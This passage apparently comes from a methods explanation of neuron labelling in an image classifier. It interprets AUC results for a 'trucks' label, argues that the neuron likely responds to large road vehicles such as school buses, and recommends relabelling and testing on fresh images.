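| Runner-up label | truck OR school bus, AUC 0.91, 6 of 100 resamples |
| Held-out AUC for school buses alone | 0.95 |

Chance can't explain this label, because it still fits on new images, no untrained network scores close to it, and the search nearly always returns it. But school buses, which the label leaves out, have a higher AUC than the trucks it includes, and 160 of the 250 most activating held-out images show something other than the labelled trucks. The label is too narrow, and the neuron may respond to large road vehicles in general. The researcher should look through those 160 images, add any missing concepts to the list and choose a new label. Testing that label would require fresh photographs, because the held-out images will have been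 used to choose it.
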